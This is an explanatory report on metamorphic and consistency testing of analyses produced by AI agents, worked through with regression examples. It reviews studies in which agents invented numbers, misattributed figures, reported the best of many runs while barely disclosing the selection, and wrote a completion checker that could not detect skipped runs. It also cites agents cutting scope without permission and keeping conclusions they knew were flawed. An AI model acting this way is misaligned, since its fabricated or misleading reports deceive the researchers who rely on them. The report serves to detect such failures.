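# Metamorphic and Consistency Testing of Analyses Written by AI Agents

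## What is metamorphic testing, and why apply it to an agent's analysis?

Metamorphic testing is a way to check a program when nobody knows the correct output. The tester runs the program, changes the input in a way that should affect the answer predictably, runs it again and compares the two answers. Software engineers have used the method since the late 1990s. It is now relevant to data analysis because AI agents (language models that choose their own steps and call tools such as a code interpreter) can produce a finished analysis from a question and a dataset.

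Suppose a researcher gives an agent a table of 2,000 workers and asks how earnings vary with schooling. The agent writes and runs a script, then reports a regression slope (the steepness of the straight line that best fits the data) of $1,900 more in yearly earnings for each extra year of schooling. The reader has no correct answer to check this against, and $1,400 or $2,300 would also have been plausible. If the agent had read the wrong column, dropped half the rows or made the figure up, the report could look just the same. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent may clean the data unreasonably or choose an unsuitable model and still produce a polished, defensible-looking report.

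### The oracle problem

A test oracle is whatever a tester uses to judge whether an output is correct. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues trace the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden. The lack of an oracle is called the oracle problem. The usual oracle is a list of expected outputs, but in 1982 Elaine Weyuker described a class of "non-testable" programs for which no such list can exist, because people write them to find the answer. The researcher likewise asked for the slope because nobody had it.

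Weyuker and Davis proposed one remedy, the pseudo-oracle, which is a second version of the program that another team writes independently. A disagreement between the two versions exposes an error. However, *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2014) notes that separately developed versions can share the same faults. This risk is presumably greater when the second "team" is another session of the same language model, with the same training and tendencies.

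A tester can sometimes reject an answer without knowing the right one. Weyuker made this point, and DevelopSense, a software-testing website, illustrates it with the cosine function. Cosine values lie between −1 and 1, so an output of 4.2 for cos(72) must be wrong. But a range check like this catches only absurd values, so it would not flag a result of $1,900 per year of schooling.

### From passed tests to metamorphic relations

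Metamorphic testing began as a way to use the tests that a program passes, which testers had been discarding. Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, argued that these tests still contain information, because a program can return a correct answer and still be faulty. In one of their examples, a search program with a single wrong index correctly finds 25 at position six in the sorted list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40. The tester then searches for the neighbours, 18 and 40, which are at positions five and seven, and the program finds neither. The method is called "metamorphic" because new test cases evolve from old ones.

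Parts of the idea were older. Manuel Blum had written checkers that tested whether a program's outputs satisfied mathematical identities, and Ammann and Knight had used such identities to recover from errors by giving a program the same information in another form. Segura, Fraser and colleagues (2016), in *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing*, credit Chen with extending the approach from identities to relations of any type, including inequalities. Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2018), in the review *Metamorphic Testing*, give the standard definition and report that the method's usefulness where no oracle exists became its main selling point only later.

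Let f be the function that a program is meant to compute, with inputs from a set X and outputs in a set Y. A metamorphic relation is a necessary property of f over two or more inputs and their outputs. In symbols, it is a relation

R ⊆ Xⁿ × Yⁿ, with n ≥ 2,

such that R(x₁, …, xₙ, f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)) holds. "Necessary" means that the property follows logically from what f is. Some of the inputs are source inputs, which the tester picks by any method, and the rest are follow-up inputs, which the tester constructs from the source inputs and, where the relation calls for it, from their outputs. To run the test, the tester puts the actual program P in place of f and looks whether the relation still holds. The requirement that n be at least two excludes the cosine check above, which involves only one run.

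The stock example is the sine function, for which sin(π − x) = sin x, or sin(180° − x) = sin x in degrees. Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2004), in *Metamorphic Testing and Beyond*, work it through with numbers:

1. Source run: the tester gives the program 57.3° and gets 0.8415. Without an oracle, nothing more can be learned from this output alone.
2. Transformation: the relation supplies the new input, 180° − 57.3° = 122.7°.
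3. Follow-up run: the program returns 0.8402 for 122.7°.
4. Comparison: the two outputs should agree up to rounding error. They do not, so this pair of runs is a violation, and the program is faulty.

At no point did the tester need the true sine of either angle.

The same paper describes a faulty sine program that gave correct outputs for the five angles whose sines every textbook lists (0, π/6, π/4, π/3 and π/2). It then uses ten relations to build follow-up runs from those angles. The program violated two of the ten relations when starting from 0 and seven when starting from π/2. The relations also differed widely in how often they exposed the fault. The relation above failed for two of the five angles, while sin(x + 2π) = sin x held for all five, so a tester who used only that relation would have missed the fault.

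### Relations for quantitative work

Relations need not be equalities, and four kinds matter most for a numerical analysis. An invariance relation requires a given change to the input to leave the answer unchanged. For example, shuffling the rows of the workers' table must not change the slope. The 1998 report contains a similar relation, in which swapping two equations in a linear system leaves its solution unchanged. A sign relation requires a given change to reverse the sign of the answer, or an effect to have a stated direction. If the tester multiplies every earnings figure by −1, the slope must become −$1,900.

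Under a monotonicity relation, raising a given input can move the answer in only one direction. Segura and colleagues illustrate this with a search engine, where adding a keyword to a query should never increase the number of results. In their example, Google returned about 4.2 million results for "metamorphic" and 8,380 for "metamorphic testing". A partition relation requires the results for the parts of a dataset to combine into the result for the whole. For example, the agent's counts of workers in each region must add up to its count for the full table.

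Someone has to supply these relations, and a wrong one makes correct work fail the test. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models (2026)* describes this as a persistent weakness of the method, since testers guess the relations, mine them from data or crowd-source them. A regression slope is an easier case because its relations follow from its defining formula.

One research group tested compilers with a simple relation. If statements that a particular input never reaches are deleted from a C program, the compiled program should behave as before on that input. The group found over 100 faults in GCC and LLVM, two very widely used compilers. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, lists Meta, NASA and Google among the organisations that have deployed metamorphic testing. In work closer to data analysis, Poon, Kuo and colleagues proposed the method for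 people who build spreadsheets without training as programmers (*How can non-technical end users effectively test their spreadsheets?*). Readers of an agent's report often lack that training too.

### Where a false number can enter an agent's work

In an agentic workflow, a language model chooses its own steps, calls tools and writes up the result. The workflow is a chain that runs from the question through data retrieval, code and a result file to a written report, whereas a sine program is a single piece of code. *Data Agents* (2026) describes a system that splits a plain-language request into sub-tasks and hands them to specialised agents for finding data, cleaning it, and choosing, training and evaluating a model. A pipeline in *MUSE* (2026), a system for understanding and steering data-science agents, has seven fixed stages and produces files including a cleaned table, a metrics file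 and a final report.

Each link can introduce a false number. The agent may misread the question and compute hourly pay where the researcher meant yearly earnings. During retrieval, it may open the wrong source. *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026), a benchmark for data agents, describes an agent that looked for a book's language in the description column when a different column held it. Retrieval can also return a partial or corrupted table, which the agent may use as if it were complete, an error called silent ingestion. The code may then apply the wrong operation to the right data. In the same benchmark, a text pattern meant to extract the year of publication matched part of the book's ISBN. The benchmark's error analysis found that agents chose the wrong data less often than they had the right data and then planned the calculation badly or made a mistake in the code.

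The result file brings a different danger. By this point the agent may have run several versions of the analysis, and a figure from one can end up under the heading of another. That is a misattributed number: a real value, but one that belongs to another experiment, metric or run. At the last link the model composes the report as text, and nothing in that process forces a figure in a sentence to match the figure in the file. The model may write an invented number, one that no computation or source produced. (How often agents do either is a question for experiment.)

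Few of these errors stop the program. In *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026), a benchmark in which agents reuse published neuroscience data, failures were rarely simple execution errors. One category was assumptions about what the data contained or meant that the agent had not checked against the raw data or its documentation. Automatic repair often starts only after a crash. The feedback mechanism in *Data Agents*, for example, runs when the pipeline encounters an error, so a script that uses the wrong column without crashing would not trigger it. Even when there is a crash, the visible error is often a downstream symptom that gives little evidence of which earlier step went wrong, according to *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (2026). The pipeline in *MUSE* allows a failed stage one retry and then continues, with an instruction to document the failure in the final report, so whether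 the reader learns of the failure depends on what the agent writes.

### What exactly is under test

A metamorphic test of a sine program runs the program twice, but a tester working with an agent can apply a relation to the code the agent wrote, the agent itself or the report it delivers. The same relation tests something different in each case.

The option that takes the least work is to rerun the agent's script unchanged on the changed table. If the script reads only the first 1,000 of the 2,000 rows, shuffling them will almost certainly change the slope and expose the fault. *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* similarly tests the mathematical model that a language model wrote, using provably valid relations from optimisation theory. But the unchanged script repeats every choice the agent made in writing it. If it uses household income as personal earnings,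 it will do so on the shuffled table too, and the slope will not change.

Rerunning the agent from the start means giving the changed table to a fresh session, in which the agent again decides how to clean the data and which model to fit. This costs far more than rerunning a script. It also adds noise, because an agent's answer can change even when the task is identical, which is called rerun disagreement. In *Neurodata Without Boredom*, where each agent tried every task three times, most errors showed up as variation between the attempts. The tester can't remove this disagreement just by making the model always pick its most probable next word. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* that outputs may still differ because of the software and hardware.

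A single mismatched pair of sessions therefore proves little, and the tester has to compare groups of runs statistically. Rewolinski and colleagues do this with yes-or-no research questions, which the agent answers on a scale from 0 to 100. They make five kinds of changes that should not affect the answer, such as replacing the column names with generic labels, and run the agent 20 times under each. They then repeat all 100 runs on data in which they have shuffled every column independently to remove any real associations. They measure how much the two sets of answers overlap, because an agent that answers the same way on real and shuffled data has not based its answer on the data.

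The written report is the last candidate. Suppose the script computes $1,900 and the report prints $2,100. Tests of the script won't catch the mismatch, and neither will a test of the agent that looks only at its result files. To test the report, the tester has to apply the relation to figures taken from the text of the source and follow-up reports. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) instead compares end states, for agents that carry out tasks. Two descriptions of one task should lead to the same end state, such as a booked meeting, whatever the agent writes about it. That is sensible when the booking is the product, but the product of an analysis is the report people read, which a test of the files alone leaves out.

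Metamorphic tests compare one run with another, and coherence and provenance checks complement them. A coherence check looks for contradictions within a single report, such as text that mentions 2,000 workers when the regional counts add up to 1,952. Consistency checks extend this to a language model's answers to related questions, which must all be able to be true together. A provenance check compares a reported number with the agent's own records to establish whether it comes from the run or source that the report names. A coherence check requires only the report, a provenance check requires the agent's files and logs, and a metamorphic test requires the original data and a way to rerun the script or the agent.

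## What false numbers do agents report, and how often?

The slope of $1,900 in the agent's report on schooling and earnings could be false in five ways. The agent could have invented it, copied it from a different analysis, computed it correctly from bad data, or computed it with an unsuitable method. The agent could also have run the analysis many times and reported only the most favourable result. Researchers have documented all five in real agents, and the evidence that would expose the number is in a different place for each.

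### Five kinds of false number

In *From FAIR to AWARE*, Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues (2026) catalogue 28 incidents, including cases of invented numbers, from four agent systems that their group built for climate and environmental data. In two of the systems, agents failed to download climate-model output and filled the variables meant for it with random numbers. The variables kept names that marked them as model output, so any later step would have processed the random values as data. The group now uses a checker that stops scripts containing this pattern, and it has already been triggered in practice. Another system stated that an inland city was "approximately 392 kilometres" from the nearest coast. This was roughly right, but the model's input data included no such distance, so the reader had no grounds for relying on the figure.

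A misattributed number is harder to spot than an invented one because it appears in the agent's files. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, traced figures in papers that agents had written for a research benchmark. In one case, an agent reported that a method increased the number of CNOT gates (a basic two-qubit operation) in a quantum circuit by a factor of 1.57, but in the agent's files 1.57 was the number of seconds that one step took. In another case, the paper credited the agent's new method with a fidelity score of 0.9992 that came from the baseline run. About four in five of the unsupported numbers in their sample were misattributed.

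A correct calculation can also produce a false number if it starts from the wrong data. One climate system in the Earth-science catalogue looked up temperatures on a grid with longitudes from 0 to 360 degrees, but searched it using users' longitudes, which were negative for western locations. Every negative value matched cells near the prime meridian. A question about New York, at −74 degrees, would have drawn on temperatures from eastern Spain, which lies at the same latitude. The fault lasted around fourteen months because nothing crashed and the temperatures looked plausible. In a case of silent ingestion, a different system asked for observations from all months, received a stored file that covered only June to August, and used it as the baseline for comparing several climate models.

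The wrong method produces a false number even from good data. One pipeline in the catalogue estimated future climate change by subtracting a reanalysis (a reconstruction of past weather that blends observations with a model) from a climate model's projections. The difference included the climate model's systematic error, which added to the estimated warming and accounted for most of an apparent regional drying. Standard practice is to subtract the same model's simulation of the past.

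Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, describe a subtler case, in which an agent compared methods for forecasting heating and cooling energy use. Its simple model beat a neural network by 22.4%. The arithmetic was correct, but the network had barely trained. It explained under 8% of the variation in the data, and the agent itself noted that over 60% is typical. The agent called the finding "uninterpretable" in its self-review, yet the abstract opened with the 22.4% figure.

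The fifth kind, the best of many runs, appears in InnovationEval, which Owen published at the research group Epoch AI in October 2026. According to a summary by Alfaqeeh and colleagues, agents carried out many near-identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. The agents mentioned the selection only in passing or not at all, although their transcripts showed that they were aware of it. Removing the out-of-scope selection eliminated most of the claimed improvement.

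Reporting only the best of several runs inflates a result. Suppose a method has a true accuracy of 80%, and chance differences between runs follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one percentage point. The best of 20 independent runs will average about 81.9%. The best run's score is real, appears in the logs, and can be reproduced by repeating that run with the same random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices). It is misleading because the report leaves out the other 19 runs.

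Agents can also misjudge their results while they are still working. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) includes records of agents trying to speed up the training of a small language model. Only 16% of the results that the agents read as improvements truly beat the best result so far in that run, but later experiments built on 91% of them. On a hardware-design benchmark, 29% of the supposed improvements were real.

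### *Into the Unknown*: 135 papers, 21 passes

These cases show what can go wrong but not how often. Kuznetsov and colleagues warn against inferring rates from their catalogue, because they chose the incidents to illustrate types of failure. Estimating a rate requires giving many agents the same tasks and auditing everything they hand in. Lee, Kim and colleagues did this with nine agents and 15 open scientific problems in *Into the Unknown* (October 2026).

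The problems came from ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US Department of Energy national laboratories. Each scientist proposed follow-ups to their own papers, and as far as they knew, nobody had published these follow-ups. The fields ranged from quantum computing to materials science. One task was to find how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. None of the problems had an answer key, so the benchmark is subject to the oracle problem.

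Each agent received the original paper with its code and data, and a task specification. It had to return a new paper, the code behind it and the execution logs. Agents had no time limit, and the researchers relaunched them for up to five rounds so they could review and improve their own work. The specification also set rules of conduct, including that every number in the new paper had to trace to an entry in the logs.

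OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra graded each submission four times against two rubrics, or lists of criteria, with access to the paper, code and logs. The integrity rubric covered anything that would make a paper untrustworthy whatever its findings, such as results with no source in the logs or code that does not implement the method in the paper. The other rubric covered completeness and the scientist's own standard for success. Claude Opus 5 drafted both rubrics, and the scientists corrected them. A criterion counted as passed only if the submission passed it in at least three of the four gradings. The main rule required a submission to pass every integrity criterion. Lee and colleagues also report results under a looser rule that required passing at least 90% of them.

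None of the 135 submissions met the full standard, and 114 failed the integrity check. The 21 that passed it came from three agents.

| Agent | Integrity criteria passed | Submissions passing all of them (of 15) | Submissions passing at least 90% | Submissions with numbers that contradict the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 97.8% | 11 | 13 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 88.7% | 6 | 9 | 3 |
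| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.6% | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5% | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| GLM 5.3 | 54.4% | 0 | 0 | 11 |

The most common fault was a mismatch between the paper and its code, which the judge recorded in 90 submissions. Reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence in 85 submissions, and 68 submissions claimed work that the agent had not done. A submission could have several faults. The judge also found 23 submissions that used held-out test data during development, 15 that misreported the baseline's results and two that presented hard-coded values as computed ones.

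Some of the mismatches were modest. Alfaqeeh and colleagues, who read the judge's written reasons, mention a paper that claimed 400 rounds of training when the logs showed 320, and another that claimed ten random seeds when the agent had run nine. A reader could not safely trust how the 114 failed papers described their work, but not all of them were full of made-up results.

The agents had clear instructions and ample time, so Lee and colleagues read the step-by-step records of 64 submissions to find out what went wrong. They found lenient self-verification in 58 submissions, meaning that an agent treated a narrow check as proof that it had met a broader requirement, or accepted a result despite contrary evidence. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. It then wrote a completion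 checker that took its list of experiments from the launch script instead of the plan, so the checker could not detect the omission. It reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs had never started.

In 34 of the 64 submissions, the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement but documented the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution instead of fixing it. In 21, it cut the scope of the work without permission, for example by running fewer experiments. Lee and colleagues found no meaningful association between running time and the share of integrity criteria passed when they compared different papers by the same agent.

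GPT-6-Astra was both the judge and the best-scoring agent, which is a reason to doubt its verdicts. They were fairly repeatable, with all four gradings reaching the same integrity decision on 86.5% of the 52 submissions tested. The study also compared the grading with the opinions of human experts, but it did not ask the experts to check the numbers against the logs. They commented on whether the papers met their goals, and on the papers' weaknesses and quality.

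As a better test of the integrity verdicts, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions with the same rubric. OpenAI's agents again had the cleanest record, so bias toward its own maker's models probably does not explain GPT-6-Astra's ranking. The judges agreed less on the number of passes, with Claude Opus 5.5 passing 12 of the 30 submissions and GPT-6-Astra only six. The researchers did not settle which judge was right where the two disagreed.

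### Why the rates differ so much

Fei and colleagues report far lower rates of outright fabrication. They built 100 tasks from published papers in seven scientific fields. For each task, they gave the agents the background and the unresolved problem but not the published result. Eight agents attempted every task, for a total of 800 runs. A judge agent read the reports, code, data and logs, and labelled each run using a list of 45 failure patterns.

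One of the patterns is "result hallucination", meaning fabricated metrics or tables. The judge found it in three of 100 runs for Claude Opus 4.8, three for Claude Sonnet 5 and 36 for Qwen3.7-Max, the highest count. Claims that did not trace to anything the agent had executed were much more common, appearing in 60.5% of all runs. In 72.1% of runs, the code departed from the method in the report. In the most common pattern, found in 82.5% of runs, the agent identified a serious flaw in its own work but reported the conclusion unchanged, as in the energy forecast.

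Lee and colleagues report that MLR-Bench, a 2025 benchmark of open-ended machine-learning research, found fabricated or invalidated results in roughly 80% of its coding-agent tasks. This figure is now mainly of historical interest because it describes an earlier generation of agents. It also measures something different from the 84% of submissions that failed in *Into the Unknown*, where an integrity failure could be a wrong description of the method without any false result.

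Differences in definition probably account for much of the spread in reported rates. Both 2026 studies tested Claude Opus 4.8, so its results allow a rough comparison. Three per cent of its runs contained hallucinated results as Fei and colleagues define them. *Into the Unknown* reports that 12 of the model's 15 papers contained numbers that contradicted the evidence, and that all 15 failed on integrity. These findings are compatible because a number taken from the wrong run contradicts the evidence but isn't fabricated.

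The tasks differ too. *Into the Unknown* required full scientific papers, and the 99 that Alfaqeeh and colleagues could process automatically contained an average of 147 numbers with at least two significant digits. If each of 147 numbers had an independent 1% chance of being wrong, 77% of papers would contain at least one wrong number. The error rate per paper can therefore be high even when the rate per number is low, and studies that count different units are not comparable.

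The number of failures a judge finds also depends on what it can read. Fei and colleagues tested their judge on 50 runs labelled by human experts. With access to all the files, it found 80.7% of the failures the experts had identified, while a language model that read only the transcript, in a single pass, found 63.5%. Studies that rely on transcripts or finished reports will therefore tend to find fewer problems. The judge with file access also made mistakes, and about 15% of the failures it flagged were not in the experts' labels. Fei and colleagues do not give its accuracy for each pattern, so a count as low as three in 100 is quite uncertain. The judge in *Into the Unknown* also had the files, but according to Alfaqeeh and colleagues it examined only a few headline numbers per paper, so it could have missed errors elsewhere.

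*Into the Unknown* rejected a submission if it failed any one of about 18 integrity criteria. An agent with an independent 95% chance of meeting each criterion would pass all 18 only about 40% of the time. The looser 90% rule raises the number of passes from 21 to 31, but the other six agents still have no passes. Strictness therefore explains part of the high failure rate for the three best agents and very little of it for the rest.

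Fei and colleagues found that invented evidence was much rarer in the strongest systems, while unsupported claims were about equally common in all eight systems. They concluded that stronger models are unlikely to remove unsupported claims, because the agents can already compare a report with its files but don't. Results for the newer agents in *Into the Unknown* are evidence against this. The judge found mismatches between paper and code in all 15 of Claude Opus 4.8's submissions, but in only five of Claude Opus 5.5's and none of GPT-6-Astra's. This is one benchmark with a contested judge, and GPT-6-Astra still failed the integrity check on four of 15 papers. Still, the results suggest that the rate of unsupported claims depends heavily on the model, and that figures from even a few months earlier may not apply to the agent that wrote a given report.

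## Which relations should a quantitative analysis satisfy?

For most of the statistics in an analysis, the formula itself supplies the relations. Five rows of data are enough to show how:

| x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | 2 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

The y values have a total of 20 and a mean, ȳ, of 4. The mean of x, x̄, is 3. Ordinary least-squares regression, the standard way to fit a straight line, picks the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances from the points. Its slope is

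b = Sxy / Sxx, where Sxy = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) and Sxx = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)².

The x values differ from their mean by −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, so Sxx = 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 10. The y values differ from theirs by −2, 0, 1, 0 and 1, so Sxy = 4 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 2 = 6. The slope is b = Sxy/Sxx = 0.6. The intercept, the line's height at x = 0, is ȳ − b·x̄ = 4 − 1.8 = 2.2.

A regression report usually adds two figures about uncertainty. The standard error (SE) estimates how much the slope would vary from one sample to another. It depends on the residuals, the vertical gaps between the points and the line, which here are −0.8, 0.6, 1.0, −0.6 and −0.2. Their squares add up to 2.4, the residual sum of squares (RSS). With n rows,

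SE = √(RSS / ((n − 2)·Sxx)) = √(2.4 / (3 × 10)) = 0.283.

The p-value is the probability of getting a slope at least this far from zero if x and y were unrelated. It depends on the ratio b/SE and on n − 2. Here b/SE is 2.12 and the p-value is 0.124.

One rearrangement shortens most of the derivations. The distances xᵢ − x̄ add up to zero, so ȳ cancels out of Sxy and

b = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)yᵢ / Sxx.

The slope is thus a weighted sum of the y values, with weights −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2.

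### A working catalogue

The table lists how five common statistics must respond when a tester changes the data and the analysis stays the same.

| Change to the data | Total of y | Mean of y | Slope | Standard error of the slope | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the rows or rename the columns | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Multiply every y by a > 0 | × a | × a | × a | × a | Same |
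| Multiply every x by k > 0 | Same | Same | ÷ k | ÷ k | Same |
| Add c to every y | + nc | + c | Same | Same | Same |
| Add c to every x | Same | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Negate every y | Negated | Negated | Negated | Same | Same |
| Duplicate every row | × 2 | Same | Same | × √((n − 2)/(2n − 2)) | Falls, unless the slope is 0 |
| Split the rows into parts | Parts add up | Average of parts, weighted by row counts | Recompute from the parts' sums | Recompute from the parts' sums | Recompute from the parts' sums |
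| Shuffle y against x | Same | Same | Averages 0 over many shuffles | No fixed value | Below 0.05 in about 5% of shuffles |
| Add c·x to every y | + cΣx | + c·x̄ | + c | Same | No fixed direction |
| Raise one value, yⱼ, by d | + d | + d/n | + d(xⱼ − x̄)/Sxx | No fixed direction | No fixed direction |

### Order, units and signs

Every formula above is a sum over rows, so reordering the rows does not change the result. Renaming columns does not change it either, because the formulas do not use column names. In a regression with several explanatory columns, swapping two of them must swap their slopes.

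In *Testing Multiple Linear Regression Systems with Metamorphic Testing*, Luu, Lau and colleagues (2021) reproduced a real fault in scikit-learn, a popular Python library. They trained a model on one table, then used it to make predictions on a copy with two columns swapped. The predictions changed even though the column names still matched. Users had reported the problem in 2016, and it was still there when the group wrote its paper.

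A change of units multiplies a column by a constant. Doubling every y doubles every term of the weighted sum, so the slope rises from 0.6 to 1.2. The residuals also double, so the standard error doubles to 0.566, and b/SE and the p-value stay the same. Multiplying x by 12, as when converting years to months, multiplies Sxy by 12 and Sxx by 144, so the original slope falls to 0.6/12 = 0.05. Likewise, the agent's $1,900 per year of schooling must become about $158 per month.

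Negating every y changes the sign of every term, so the slope becomes −0.6. The squared residuals don't change, so the standard error doesn't either. The two-sided p-value stays at 0.124, but a one-sided p-value, which counts only slopes in one direction, goes from 0.062 to 0.938. A tester therefore has to know whether the reported p-value is one-sided or two-sided.

Adding 10 to every y also adds 10 to ȳ. The distances from the mean don't change, so the slope stays at 0.6 and only the intercept changes, rising by 10 to 12.2. Adding 10 to every x also leaves the slope unchanged, but lowers the intercept by 10 × 0.6 = 6, to −3.8.

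This last pair of relations is valid only if the regression has an intercept. Suppose a script omits the intercept by mistake and forces the line through the origin. The slope is then Σxᵢyᵢ/Σxᵢ² = 66/55 = 1.2, twice what it should be. Doubling y gives 2.4 and negating y gives −1.2, so the faulty script satisfies both of those relations. But adding 10 to every y changes the slope to 216/55 = 3.93, when it should stay the same. The mistake is common, and Luu and colleagues cite users of Python, Matlab and R who got wrong regressions by mishandling the intercept.

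A less obvious relation in the same paper is that adding a point exactly on the fitted line must not move the line. In the example, the line predicts 2.2 + 0.6 × 6 = 5.8 at x = 6, and adding the row (6, 5.8) leaves the slope at 0.6. The old line had the smallest total squared error on the five original rows, and its error on the new row is zero, so no other line can have a smaller total on all six.

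The group proved 11 such relations and tried them on five regression programs, using 4,430 faults it had seeded in them. Among the runs that still produced properly formatted numbers, a test exposed the fault 31.6% of the time on average. Adding a point on the fitted line did best, at about 50%, and shifting an explanatory variable reached 48%. Negating y did worst, at 8.7%, probably because many faulty programs, like the script without an intercept, still compute a weighted sum of the y values, which changes sign when y does.

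### Duplicated rows and partitions

Duplicating every row doubles both sums, so the slope is 12/20 = 0.6, as before. The residual sum of squares doubles to 4.8, while n − 2 goes from 3 to 8. The standard error becomes

√(4.8 / (8 × 20)) = √0.03 = 0.173.

Duplicating every row lowers the p-value from 0.124 to 0.0085, although the copies contain no new information. A correct program reports this misleadingly small value because the formula treats every row as a separate observation. For a table of 2,000 workers, duplication should shrink the standard error to about 71% of its original size.

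This relation suits a fixed script better than an agent. An agent may well delete the duplicate rows while cleaning the data, which would be sensible, and report 0.283 again. To test the agent itself, the tester would have to give the copies new identifiers and describe them as separate observations.

When a dataset is split into parts, the way the parts' results should combine depends on the statistic. If the first two rows form one part and the last three another, the totals of y are 6 and 14, which add up to the overall total of 20. The means are 3 and 4.67. Weighting them by the number of rows gives the overall mean, (2 × 3 + 3 × 4.67)/5 = 4, while their unweighted average is 3.83.

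Slopes don't combine in either way. The first part has a slope of 2 and the second a slope of 0, and the row-weighted average of these is 0.8. To recover 0.6, the tester has to add up the sums from which the slope is built. The parts' values of Σx are 3 and 12, of Σy 6 and 14, of Σx² 5 and 50, and of Σxy 10 and 56. From the combined sums, Sxy = 66 − (15 × 20)/5 = 6 and Sxx = 55 − 15²/5 = 10. (The standard error also needs Σy².)

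Even the relation for totals requires every row to belong to exactly one part. If 48 of the 2,000 workers have no region on record, the regional counts will add up to 1,952 even if the arithmetic is correct. People who test database queries run into the same problem with blank values. Counts of distinct people also fail to add up if somebody moved and appears in two regions.

### Shuffled labels and planted effects

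Shuffling the y values at random across the rows destroys any real link between x and y, so the estimated effect should be zero on average, though not in every shuffle. The values 2, 4, 4, 5 and 5 have 30 distinct orderings. Their average slope is exactly zero because each y value falls on each x equally often, but only four have a slope of zero. The slopes range from −0.7 to 0.7, with a standard deviation of 0.39.

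An agent can therefore report a slope of 0.5 on one shuffled copy of this table without violating the relation. The average slope over 100 shuffles should lie within about 0.08 of zero. If that average is far from zero, the reported number does not come from the link between the two columns.

The shuffled slopes are also a check on the original result. Four of the 30 orderings, or 13%, have a slope at least as far from zero as 0.6, which is close to the p-value of 0.124. This comparison assumes that the rows are interchangeable. In a time series, neighbouring values tend to be similar. Shuffling also destroys that similarity, so a chance trend can look more unusual than it is.

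The opposite test adds an effect of known size. If the tester adds c·x to every y, the slope rises by exactly c, because the weighted sum grows by c·Σ(xᵢ − x̄)xᵢ/Sxx and Σ(xᵢ − x̄)xᵢ equals Sxx. With c = 1, the y values become 3, 6, 8, 8 and 10, and the slope becomes 1.6. The residuals do not change, so the standard error stays at 0.283.

A tester can also shuffle the data first, which removes the original relationship, and then plant an effect. If the planted effect is 1, the slope will be 1 plus whatever slope the shuffle produced by chance. With five rows, it could easily be 0.6 or 1.4, but a larger table narrows this range. The tester can keep the planted size secret, which is an advantage over a doubling test, because anyone who knows the original slope can answer a doubling test without analysing any data.

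### Plausible relations that are false

Raising a y value can raise the slope, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on the x value. The last y has a weight of (5 − 3)/10 = 0.2, so raising it by 1 increases the slope from 0.6 to 0.8. The first y has a weight of −0.2, so raising it by 1 instead lowers the slope from 0.6 to 0.4. Raising the middle y has no effect. In the workers' table, a pay rise for somebody with little schooling flattens the line.

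The valid monotonicity relation applies only to rows where x is above its mean. In a regression with control variables (other columns whose influence the analyst wants to hold constant), x must be higher than the controls would predict for that row.

Controls also make sign relations unreliable. Suppose the five-row table has a third column, z, with the values 3, 6, 8, 8 and 10. In every row, y = z − x, so a regression of y on both x and z fits perfectly and gives x a slope of −1, whereas the regression on x alone gave 0.6. Between the third and fourth rows, z stays at 8 while x rises from 3 to 4 and y falls from 5 to 4. When the control is a group, such as a region or a hospital department, statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

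The slope without the control equals the slope with it, plus the coefficient of z times the slope of z on x. Here that is −1 + 1 × 1.6 = 0.6. The sign is certain to stay the same if z has no linear relationship with x in the data, or if the coefficient of z is zero. Otherwise, a sign relation is valid only for a fixed list of controls. When the tester reruns a whole agent, the agent may choose different controls in the new session and report the opposite sign without any mistake in the calculation.

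The overall median can't be calculated from the medians and sizes of the parts. The y values in the first two rows have a median of 3, those in the last three have a median of 5, and the median of all five is 4. If the first two values were 1 and 5 instead of 2 and 4, their median would still be 3, but the overall median would be 5. However, the overall median must lie between the smallest and largest of the parts' medians, which is a weaker relation.

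Other relations fail when the analyst changes the method. Economists often regress the logarithm of earnings. Doubling all earnings then adds the same constant to every logarithm, so the slope stays the same instead of doubling. Ridge regression, which shrinks slopes towards zero, adds a penalty to Sxx. With a penalty of 2, the slope is 6/12 = 0.5. According to the catalogue, doubling every x should halve the slope to 0.25, but it gives 12/42 = 0.29.

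### Stating the conditions

A relation therefore needs a statement of when it applies. The catalogue assumes that the follow-up run uses the same method, controls and rows as the source run. If the script is fixed, the tester can confirm this by reading the code. For instance, row order does not affect a regression, but it can affect a script that computes changes from one row to the next or assigns rows to a training set by position.

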